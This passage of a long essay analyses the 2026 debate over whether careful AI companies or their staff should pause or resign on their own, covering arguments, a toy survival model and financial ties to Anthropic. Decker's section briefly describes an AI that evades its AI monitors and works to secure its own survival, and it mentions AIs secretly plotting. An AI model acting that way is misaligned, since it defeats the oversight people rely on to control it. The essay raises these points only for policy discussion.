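Alexander objected because Plan C requires a careful company with a long lead, a good alignment team and the will to use that lead when the time comes. If that company stops for good and its rivals don't, it loses the lead. If its alignment researchers resign, it will make worse use of whatever lead remains. Alexander thought people were proposing to give all this up for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or for none. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander even expected SURA to make Plan A less likely.

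The definition of SURA is narrow because it covers only people who have no plan for failure. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants the United States to stop before China does, but this unilateral pause isn't SURA because Lifland would have the United States start again if negotiations failed.

Alexander also believed, by Mowshowitz's account, that rationalists and effective altruists had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. Mowshowitz denied that there was even a consensus for working only on Plan A. In the LessWrong poll of August 2025, support for a pause in one country alone was near zero, which favours Mowshowitz's view, though only 30 people voted. Opinion may have changed after the incident of July 2026. Still, *Against SURA* received 515 points on LessWrong, which would be surprising if nearly everyone there already disagreed with it, although people also upvote posts that they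 disagree with but find useful.

### When stopping alone would be worth it

An invented model makes it easier to see what each side has to estimate. Let *p* be the chance that the world gets Plan A without SURA, and let *a* and *c* be the chances that humanity survives under Plan A and under Plan C. Suppose that SURA raises the chance of Plan A by *d*, but lowers the chance of surviving under Plan C by *e*. Without SURA, humanity's chance of survival is

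*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

With SURA, it is

(*p* + *d*)*a* + (1 − *p* − *d*)(*c* − *e*).

Subtracting one from the other shows that SURA helps only if

*d*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p* − *d*)*e*.

The left side is the gain in the worlds that SURA moves from Plan C to Plan A. The right side is the loss in the worlds that end up with Plan C anyway. The table assumes a 10 per cent chance of Plan A without SURA and a 90 per cent chance of survival under Plan A.

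| Chance of surviving under Plan C | How much SURA lowers that chance | How much SURA must raise the chance of Plan A to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 points | 10 points |
| 50 per cent | 1 point | 2.2 points |
| 10 per cent | 5 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 per cent | 1 point | 1.1 points |

On the figures in the top row, SURA would have to double the chance of a global pause, from 10 to 20 per cent, just to break even. If Plan C offers only a 10 per cent chance of survival and SURA still lowers that chance by five points, the chance of a pause has to rise by only about 5.3 points. But that assumes SURA destroys half of Plan C's value. If it instead destroys a tenth of Plan C's value in both cases, the required rise is 10 points in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in a race therefore has more to gain from Plan A and less to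 lose by damaging Plan C.

A single resignation changes all these chances by tiny amounts, so whether it helps depends on the ratio between its two effects. With a 50 per cent chance of surviving under Plan C, the resignation must raise the chance of Plan A by at least 2.25 times as much as it lowers the chance of surviving under Plan C. With a 10 per cent chance, the required ratio is only about 1.1.

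Nobody has measured these quantities, and people disagree about whether some of them are even positive. If *e* is zero or negative, anything that makes Plan A more likely is worth doing. If Alexander is right that SURA makes Plan A less likely, *d* is negative, and SURA does harm unless it improves Plan C. The model also includes only two plans, and Mowshowitz objected that there are more than two possible outcomes. It leaves out the moral objection to building the technology.

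### Does stopping ruin the fallback?

Mowshowitz agreed that humanity might well have to rely on Plan C, and called this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepted that if everyone followed SURA exactly, this would harm Plan C. But nobody can make everyone follow it. A campaigner can only persuade a few more people to resign or speak out, and Mowshowitz thought the effect of that was much less obvious. He guessed that reasonable versions of SURA would help Plan C on balance, though he wasn't sure.

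He thought the activities Alexander had assigned to one plan or the other usually helped both. Public alarm, for instance, is supposed to help Plan A, but it could also help Plan C if customers and politicians pressed a leading company to use its lead to work on safety instead of its next product. In the model, *e* would then be negative.

Mowshowitz defended resignations in particular, under the heading "People Quitting Major Labs While Raising Alarms Obviously Works". Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is good evidence that a resignation can get attention, but weak evidence that it changes a company's plans. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later, but he may have been working on it for some time, and the staff had published their joint statement in July.

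Mowshowitz also argued that a careful company uses up time everyone needs when it builds a lead, because it can only do so by making AI more capable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless company would build a superintelligence in 36 months if its careful competitor shut down. If the competitor keeps racing, the careless company copies some of its methods and needs only 30 months, while the careful one could finish in 24. The careful company then has a six-month lead, but alignment researchers get 24 ordinary months and six with almost superintelligent assistants, instead of 36 ordinary months.

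That could still be a good trade-off. Alexander expects research done on the brink of superintelligence to be especially valuable, and in this example the careful company's AI also comes out first. It is a bad trade-off if those assistants can't be trusted with alignment research, or if the company doesn't stop at month 24.

Mowshowitz also thought that work on the two plans was complementary. Seth Herd and a LessWrong user called cousin_it took up the similar question of how people should divide their money and effort between aligning AI and slowing it down. They wrote statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both agreed to stop. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) report that they convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together, which hadn't happened when they used the same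 method for an earlier debate. A budget leaves more room for compromise than a decision about whether to resign, because a donor can fund both alignment research and campaigning.

### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), published in *TIME* at the beginning of October, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. A month later he responded to Alexander in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He complained that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea and had admitted as much deep into his post.

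In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped trying to make its AI more capable. The pause might cover all its frontier training runs, or also smaller experiments aimed at improving capabilities. The company moves the affected staff to alignment and products, so nobody loses their job. It resumes training if others don't pause in response. This condition depends on what rivals do, unlike those in a responsible scaling policy, which originally depended on how dangerous a model is.

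Irving wanted the company to start with its own definition of the pause. It could base this definition on its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than finding one that suits every company in the world. It would then offer to work with other companies and countries on a stronger, shared definition.

A pause like this does limited damage to Plan C. If a company with a six-month lead stops for two months and nobody follows, it still has a lead of about four months and has done two extra months of alignment work, though on weaker models than Plan C calls for. If the pause lowered the chance of surviving under Plan C from 50 to 49 per cent, it would only have to raise the chance of a global pause by 2.2 percentage points to make up for that.

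The threat to resume also gives rivals a reason to join. Competitors can take the lead by carrying on if a company stops unconditionally, but if it stops on Irving's terms, they gain only a couple of months before it resumes. A competitor that wants to win no matter what will accept that, but one that would prefer a joint pause to a race has some reason to stop too.

Alexander's second choice, after a global pause, is for the careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves. Irving disputed the idea that a company would more readily promise to stop if others do than actually stop first. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which he said companies tend not to do. Anthropic's 2026 policy illustrates the problem, since its promises to delay depend on evidence about rivals that the company has to judge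 for itself.

Irving's plan doesn't remove the ambiguity, though. If a rival cancels its largest training run but continues all its other research, the company that stopped first must decide whether that counts as following. But it remains stopped while it decides, whereas a company that has only made a promise continues racing.

Anthropic's delays in November were a partial move in this direction, but they were not a test of the plan because the company kept doing other work on capabilities.

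### Should alignment researchers resign?

SURA's demand on employees is the only demand that individuals can act on at once, and Alexander's definition includes people who work on alignment. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who had signed the 2023 letter, made a milder appeal. Craig Scott (2026) reported in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* on 4 December that Bengio had written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. The request fits with efforts to gain time for safer kinds of AI and for regulation.

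Part of the disagreement is about whether "prosaic" alignment, which means making existing kinds of AI behave well, does any good. Critics say its methods probably won't work on a superintelligence. They add that it speeds companies up, because a company can't sell a model that misbehaves, and that it makes a warning shot less likely. A warning shot is an accident that people survive and that frightens them into a pause. Defenders answer that what researchers are learning may carry over to a superintelligence. At the very least, they say, the work may let researchers use AIs a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and those AIs could help with the research.

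Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argued that none of this should stop anyone from taking an alignment job at a leading company. Plenty of excellent engineers want to work at these companies, so if a worried person turns the job down, somebody equally good but unworried will take it and concentrate on releasing the current model. The worried person would at least choose research that might still be useful later. They could also influence decisions from inside and resign if necessary. Halberstadt thought a resignation would impress the public and the employer far more than announcing that one had never applied. He advised people to state publicly, before they start, what would make them leave, so that their friends could hold them to it.

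A commenter called RationalElf thought this reasoning supported the opposite conclusion, and argued that if someone equally good would do the job, worried people are free to do something more useful elsewhere. RationalElf didn't believe the premise, having heard of alignment jobs that went unfilled or went to weaker candidates. But RationalElf suspected that organisations outside the companies, such as METR, reduced the risk more per person, and doubted that most people on the companies' alignment teams spoke up very assertively.

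Halberstadt replied that the replacement would be just as talented but would care about different problems. He agreed that anyone who could do theoretical alignment work outside the companies should. His advice was for people like himself, whose alternative was an ordinary software job. This is a much narrower claim than the title suggests, and it is compatible with most of what RationalElf said.

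Halberstadt himself pointed out a gap in the argument. If somebody else will take the job anyway, the same reasoning seems to allow a worried person to work on making AI more capable. He had no "black and white answer" to this, but he felt that frontier research was obviously bad and prosaic alignment borderline, so the extra influence was enough to justify only the alignment work. The argument therefore depends on a moral judgement about the work as well as a prediction about who else would do it.

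### Buterin appeals to Alexander's own ethics

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Alexander on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), with what he called "medium confidence". Buterin had counted Alexander among his top five heroes since his teens. He wrote that Alexander's essays of the 2010s shared one principle, that people should treat each other in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

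In one of those essays, Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Violence and emotional rhetoric work equally well for anyone. People who are sure they are right may feel entitled to use them, but a world where everyone reasons that way is much worse than one where no one does. Buterin added that both sides in a typical conflict have good reasons to think they are right, so imposing one's own idea of justice without mercy can look much like selfishness.

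Buterin thought Plan C was the exact opposite of this. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they must build it before the bad guys do. He compared this with the cruder position of American technologists who simply want their country to dominate AI, and concluded that in practice the two were "basically the exact same thing". He blamed a shift in the Bay Area's AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. By this he meant, roughly, that they had moved from looking for rules that most of humanity could accept to relying on a small group of trusted people.

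A Chinese company that considers itself responsible could adopt Plan C for the same reasons as Anthropic, and so could any number of other companies. Together they would produce the race that each of them regretted. More chips and faster research are also as useful to careless developers as to careful ones.

But Buterin went too far in equating the two plans. A company that follows Plan C must stop near the end and use its lead to work on alignment, which a company that only wants to win would not do. The comparison is fair only if the careful companies would fail to stop, and Alexander had listed making sure they stop as one of Plan C's requirements.

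EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports a more practical objection, that Plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused companies. Such mistrust would be a serious problem when several of these companies share the lead, because the plan then depends on them pausing together. Each would have to believe that the others had really stopped, just when a secret advantage would be most valuable.

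Buterin's own proposals included stronger defences for society, wider access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a way of splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight to the list. Many pause advocates could accept his criticism of Plan C and still dislike these proposals. No government can recall a model that anyone can download, so wide access to advanced models would make a global pause harder to enforce.

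### What kind of race is it?

Alexander replied on X. He said he was all for win-win bargaining, which was why his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone and his second a pause agreed by the careful companies. But he had never thought that people who tried their hardest to strike a bargain and failed should then press the better side to surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the four comparisons he offered:

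- He considers both main American parties dishonest, but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race.
- He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons together, but doesn't want any country to do so while its enemies keep theirs.
- He hates Twitter, but stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate the public square.

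Ben Pace offered different comparisons on 3 December. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens is arming to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a country called Badistan is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and seize power, and another country, Thirdistan, is racing to do the same first. In a third, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and a rival builds one just as deadly, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined. Pace asked whether to reward the second group in each case or condemn it along with the first.

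His last comparison was almost a literal description of the AI case. A company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device, as its competitor is doing, on the grounds that its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. He asked whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

Alexander's examples involve someone on one side of a conflict that nobody can end. Pace's examples about Mexico and the nuclear states instead put the reader in charge of a government that has already disrupted the worse group and can now deal with the other. A government with that much power over AI companies could impose Plan A, which Alexander also wants. These examples are therefore good arguments against letting a careful company keep racing after its rivals have stopped, but they don't show what its staff should do while the rivals continue.

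Pace's examples fit AI better in another respect. Ukraine can win its war without destroying itself, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing one, but a company that builds a misaligned superintelligence kills its own side along with everyone else. Choosing the lesser evil makes sense only if its victory would be much safer. If careful companies are nearly as likely as careless ones to lose control of what they build, Pace's picture of two groups with the same deadly product is more accurate.

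The timing also differs, because Ukraine is already at war, whereas Plan C requires careful companies to lengthen their lead now, while people are still trying to get a global pause. Alexander could answer that countries often arm during peace talks. But arming can also cause the conflict it is meant to prepare for, which was Buterin's worry.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Mowshowitz wrote that a person needs "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. He isn't a deontologist, but he thought such work did look rather evil by a deontologist's standards. A person who accepts a rule against such work will refuse to do it even if refusing makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, much as some people would refuse to kill one innocent person to save two.

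Alexander's comparison with Ukraine is partly an answer to this, since most people think a soldier may take part in something terrible to prevent something worse. His critics can reply that the soldier is defending people who have mostly asked for protection, whereas AI companies are putting several billion people at risk and hardly any of them have agreed to it. An engineer at a careful company can say that those people are in danger anyway and that her work reduces the danger. Whether this excuses her depends on how much weight she gives to not being one of the people who caused the harm. Mowshowitz granted that ethical people could disagree with him.

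### The cost of stopping too much

Nicholas Decker agreed with Alexander about SURA but showed none of his enthusiasm for a pause. At the top of *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), he disclosed that Mechanize, which was hiring, had sponsored the post, and he promised that his views were entirely independent of the company. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize to speed AI up, so it has an obvious interest in the question. That is a reason to examine Decker's arguments closely, but the sponsorship doesn't determine whether they are sound.

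He thinks the most likely disaster is an AI that behaves like a cancer, evading its AI monitors for long enough to cause havoc. Companies can reduce this risk by spending more on monitoring or by waiting when something looks dangerous. Both are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders stopped now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

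Decker also thought it was far too early for a pause. He thought AI would have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. An AI that wanted to survive would need robots to keep its machines running, and there aren't nearly enough of them. Each new model has taken far more computing power than the last, so he ruled out a program that improves itself and conquers the world within hours. He thought it possible but unlikely that hackers would trick the great powers into believing they were at war, or that people would use AI to make biological weapons. He expected a pause over today's models to seem as "rather silly" in hindsight as OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release GPT-2.

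The point about robots applies only to an AI that, unlike a cancer, plans sensibly for its own survival. Three years is also short if governments first have to negotiate a pause and researchers then need many years to solve alignment. His argument is better suited to the question of when a company should use its lead, on which he and Alexander largely agree.

Decker also argued that if a movement is full of people who oppose AI because they dislike change or resent success, companies will treat its warnings as a trick, like a ceasefire request from an enemy caught off balance. He thought companies are more likely to listen to people who leave them some way to make profits later, and that telling everybody no decent person works at an AI company wastes the chance to persuade them. This is one reason to think SURA could make a pause less likely. The argument is stronger if the people to persuade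 are companies rather than voters and governments, since voters don't need to believe that a campaign cares about the industry's interests.

Finally, he said that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved. People's continued survival won't prove that the AIs aren't secretly plotting, and neither will any number of AIs monitoring them. So a pause until alignment is solved would be permanent. He compared this to a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A traveller hears people say "gavagai" whenever they see a rabbit, but can never prove that it means "rabbit" rather than "female rabbit" or a curse. People still learn languages, because they settle for understanding each other well enough.

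That example undermines Decker's conclusion, because if "well enough" is an acceptable standard for releasing a powerful AI, it is also acceptable for ending a pause. The example does show that anyone who proposes a pause should say what evidence would end it. It is also less comforting than Decker intended, because a traveller who misunderstands a word can find out later and correct the mistake, and the villagers usually have no reason to deceive him.

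In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argued that a pause could become permanent for economic reasons. In wolajacy's view, two forces drive AI progress: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and investment. Investment has grown so quickly that progress looks exponential, but it depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would scare investors away and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. Restarting would then be difficult, so this might be the best chance humanity ever gets. wolajacy wrote that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and thought that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

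The argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. As long as chips keep improving, training a given model keeps getting cheaper, and eventually somebody can do it without huge investment. Pause advocates might also welcome an AI winter. And wolajacy's fear is hard to combine with the older worry about overhang. Investors could lose interest during a pause or rush in when it ends, but a critic shouldn't give both risks full weight.

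Katja Grace had already taken the opposite view on 10 November, writing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon was "way, way, way more important" than making sure not to stop it too much. She wrote that sophisticated people seemed to worry a great deal about regulating AI badly, but that bad regulation would often just slow AI down by accident, which was hardly a disaster compared with regulating it too little.

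She also thought there was little risk of a stop lasting for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about advanced AI if it is as wonderful as its supporters believe. She compared the worry to a man on fire refusing to let her put him out in case he could never get warm again. She was equally unworried about involving the public, though she thought some of her colleagues treated the public as too dangerous to rouse.

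Her confidence about restarting is in some tension with the examples she gave in 2022 to show that societies can hold technologies back. The American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines lasted about three decades before it ended. If a ban on AI lasted that long, many people now alive would miss whatever AI would have given them. But hundreds of millions of people already use AI chatbots, so a ban on AI would face much more pressure to end than the ban on vaccine trials did.

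How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, as wolajacy's slogan implies, that a permanent stop would be as bad as extinction, and that a temporary one would halve the risk from AI. For someone who shares Irving's estimate of 50 per cent, a pause is worth it unless the chance that it never ends is above one in three. For someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, the threshold is about 2.6 per cent.

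## Jobs, grants and shares: do ties to AI companies explain the split?

Nicholas Decker disclosed at the top of his post that his sponsor stood to gain from the position he defended. Some critics think similar interests explain much of the opposition to a pause. They say moderates resist stopping AI because their jobs, friends or money depend on the companies that would have to stop.

Connor Williams made this charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026 (Williams 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading the same day. The company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs 2026), and had raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News 2026).

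Williams complained that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies and were "too open to handing the future to AI". He wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Facts about money are relevant only to the first complaint, because someone could want AIs to inherit the future for philosophical reasons without owning any shares.

Holly Elmore has made the charge about particular people. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, she replied on X with one word, "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a LessWrong interview with her. She has also said that some of the effective altruists who look down on her campaigning want to work for AI companies. Shapira, who belongs to her branch of PauseAI, introduces her on his podcast, in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, as distancing herself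 from both effective altruists and rationalists.

### Who has money and jobs where

Three of effective altruism's best-known donors invested in Anthropic when it was small. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, an EA Forum post by burner2, names them as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, led the second round. The administrators of his bankrupt company sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024.

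The table sets these investments beside some of the largest known gifts to each side.

| Year | Who gave or invested | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 onwards | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Work on AI risk | More than $530 million, by Justen's count |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million |
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million |
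| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper |
| 2021 | Buterin and an anonymous donor | MIRI | Cryptocurrency worth about $20 million |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and others | Anthropic | $580 million |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | MIRI | Up to $1.6 million, to match other donations |
| 2026 | Anthropic's seven founders (a pledge) | Charities they have yet to name | About $79 billion |

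The amounts for Anthropic are totals for each funding round, so they don't show how much any one investor put in. Estimates of Open Philanthropy's spending differ. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, estimates that Open Philanthropy spent $336 million on AI safety research, but this figure may cover a narrower category or a shorter period than other estimates.

Tallinn has funded both sides. He led Anthropic's first funding round, and two years later he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He also co-founded the institute and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz's money has also reached both Anthropic and MIRI, although MIRI wasn't yet campaigning for a halt in 2020. PauseAI has had less success with the big funders, according to Elmore, who says her applications were rejected.

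People have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave.

Anthropic's leaders have sometimes played these links down. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". In the same article Amanda Askell, an early employee who used to be married to William MacAskill, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism wasn't a theme there. burner2 thought these answers weren't fully candid, which seems fair given who had funded the company and who worked there. But Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*,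 a hostile essay, points out that many effective altruists dropped the name after Bankman-Fried's fraud. Embarrassment could therefore explain the answers just as well as a wish to hide a conflict of interest.

The wealth of Anthropic's seven founders is now the largest tie by far. Each held about 240 million shares before the stock market debut, worth roughly $14 billion, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg 2026). All seven have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy. At the same price, the pledged shares are worth $79.4 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua 2026). Donating them would leave each founder with nearly $3 billion. Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

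The founders would keep control even if they gave the shares away, because a special share gives them jointly 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes.

The main check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, Anthropic says the trust is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". But a trustee who owns no shares can still have close connections to people who do. One trustee, Zach Robinson, was also running the Centre for Effective Altruism in early 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), concluded that the founders and employees, who own shares, can together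 overrule the trust.

### What a conflict of interest can establish

Nobody seriously disputes that some moderates have conflicts of interest, because they have said so themselves. *Who, in practice, pulls the EA-world fire alarm?* quotes Karnofsky telling an interviewer that with Anthropic he was "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be".

Karnofsky went into more detail in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, written before he joined the company. He said he was leaving Open Philanthropy partly to end confusion about whether he still influenced its grants. A commenter guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from an AI pause, and asked whether he would do anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting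 rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial even if she owned none, because she was the president of an AI company. He added that the conflict of interest "isn't going away" and that readers would have to decide how much weight to give it.

He also said that almost everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the value of the shares. Whether that is true depends on what his proposals are compared with. A policy of pausing when a model becomes dangerous is worse for an AI company than no limits at all, but much better than a law that stops training immediately. Critics of responsible scaling policies feared that governments would adopt such a policy instead of such a law. Karnofsky could be sincere and still be recommending the kind of restriction that would cost his family least.

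Carlsmith faced similar questions about *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). He admitted that a salary and shares might distort his judgement, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. Anthropic would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. One commenter asked why he would take shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, and he would then lose a great deal of money if the company listened.

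An Anthropic employee answered that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He had pledged half of them to charity, and he couldn't remember ever thinking about the shares when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably worry about this.

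He also admitted that his pledge barely changed his incentives, because his colleagues' much larger holdings would go to causes he also cared about. He already had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive for Anthropic to succeed commercially". At the price Sataua used, if a pause halved Anthropic's value, the founders would lose about $10 billion of the money they plan to keep, and charities would lose about $40 billion. An altruistic founder might mind the charities' loss even more than a selfish founder would mind the personal one. So pledging shares to charity is good evidence against greed, but it leaves an incentive to keep the company growing.

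A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's post argued that this could matter even among honourable people, because it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision puts humanity at risk, and people rationalise most easily when the evidence is ambiguous. That is a good reason to keep people with large holdings away from decisions about whether a model is safe, even if nobody has shown that any of them has made a bad one. For the same reason, judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial stake.

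A writer's ties to an AI company don't show whether a particular argument is wrong. Carlsmith opposes Anthropic shutting down alone partly because some of its rivals say they will continue whatever anyone else does. He thinks this also defeats the argument, which Buterin later made in a different form, that a company should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. Anyone can examine that reasoning without trusting him. He also has the impression that Anthropic's leaders take safety unusually seriously. Outsiders mostly have to take his word for this, so his salary is a good reason to be cautious about it.

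### Testing the explanation

Even if everyone at AI companies opposed a pause and everyone outside wanted one, that wouldn't show that the jobs had changed anyone's mind. Suppose that half of 100 people who worry about AI think safety work inside companies helps, and that 40 of those 50 take jobs at AI companies, along with five of the other 50. About 89 per cent of the people inside would then think such work helps, compared with 18 per cent of those outside, although nobody had changed their opinion. Finding an effect of the money would require following people's views over time or comparing people who differ only in their ties to the companies.

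The moderates' main ideas are older than Anthropic's shares. In 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed, Karnofsky already wanted to leave the hardest parts of alignment until better AI tools could help. Yudkowsky wasn't campaigning for a halt either until 2023. Money from Anthropic therefore can't explain why people were first reluctant to call for a halt. It might help explain why some dropped that reluctance after ChatGPT and others didn't, since by then the shares existed and were rising in value.

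Some people without jobs at AI companies also hold moderate views. Scott Alexander and David Manheim, for example, have both argued against a company stopping alone. People can find the argument about careless rivals convincing without owning shares in an AI company.

Critics can answer that few people in these circles are free of ties. Someone may work at a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, or live with people who work at Anthropic. The employee who had pledged half his shares thought living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected a person's outlook at least ten times as much as shares did. Grace, too, describes great concern about over-regulation as "the sophisticated and worldly position" around her, which suggests social pressure that doesn't depend on payment. But if friends and neighbours count as ties, the explanation fits too many people. MIRI, which has made some of the strongest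 demands for a halt, is also in Berkeley, and its staff have known many of the people at AI companies for years.

Several people with a lot to lose have supported slowing or stopping AI development, including Tallinn and Evan Hubinger, who said he would halt progress towards AGI for 50 years if he could. Carlsmith, who puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at more than 10 per cent, wrote just before joining Anthropic that in a wiser world neither it nor any other company would be allowed to build superintelligence with current knowledge.

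Others were willing to give up money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, according to Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel, who is hostile to Coxon, presents him as a long-time doomer who had made up his mind before he joined the industry. If so, working at two leading AI companies did not change his view. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

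These cases show that money doesn't reliably determine what people think or do. They are weaker evidence about those who stayed, since the people most willing to give up a fortune are also the most likely to leave.

There is better evidence that jobs affect what people say in public. The employee who told Max Tegmark he was afraid to sign the statement against superintelligence hadn't changed his opinion, but it didn't show up among the signatures. Many staff signed the milder letter of July 2026, which fits this pattern, though the incident at OpenAI that month had also alarmed people.

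Ties to AI companies therefore explain little about who fears AI, though they probably explain some of the silence. Their effect is hardest to judge on the question of whether a careful company should stop alone, because the sincere argument about rivals and the staff's financial interests both favor continuing. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both support a worldwide stop in principle but reject or avoid the idea of Anthropic stopping alone, and some people with no financial stake take the same position.

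### Influence as the purpose of the ties

Many moderates would say the critics have the causation backwards. The moderates took these jobs, and some donors made these investments, to influence the companies, as safety researchers had been doing since OpenAI's early years.

Carlsmith gives the fullest recent defence. He thinks a frontier company can do some things better than outsiders, including showing the public when a model behaves alarmingly and supporting the right regulation. Both would also make a pause easier to get. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he concedes that the comparison has to include what all its staff would be doing instead.

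He acknowledged that Anthropic may have absorbed too much of the safety community's talent, which could make people think alike and discourage them from criticising the company. He was joining anyway, and called this "biting the bullet". He also distrusted any plan that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when this would cripple it commercially. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its competitors did not, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

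That is close to the critics' own answer, which is that influence from inside fails exactly when the company would have to give up the most. Another answer is about complicity. In the discussion of an EA Forum post called *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, one person directs this criticism at people who think AI companies have a double-digit percentage chance of killing everyone, yet stay friendly with them or take their salaries. Someone who disagreed said they weren't very confident and might come round to Elmore's view after more thought.

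Each side can cite events from 2026. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. In October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, it told investors that it would not pace development on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. On his reading, it also told them that the core of its business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. An employee who wants a slowdown now has to argue against the plan that people relied on when they bought the shares.

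But Anthropic announced its training delays at the end of November, when it had new shareholders to please and no promise from its rivals. The delays are too small to show what would happen if safety became very expensive. Outsiders also can't tell whether worried staff caused the delays or whether the founders, who control the company, would have delayed training anyway.

### Money that has not arrived yet

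Some effective altruists worry more about future gifts than past grants. The founders' pledge is about 150 times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by Justen's count. According to Compact, six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025 across all their causes. At that rate, they would need more than 60 years to give as much as the founders have pledged. The founders may give most of the money to other causes, and Dario Amodei has written more about inequality than AI safety as a reason for the pledge. But even a tenth of it would be nearly $8 billion, and employees also have shares to give.

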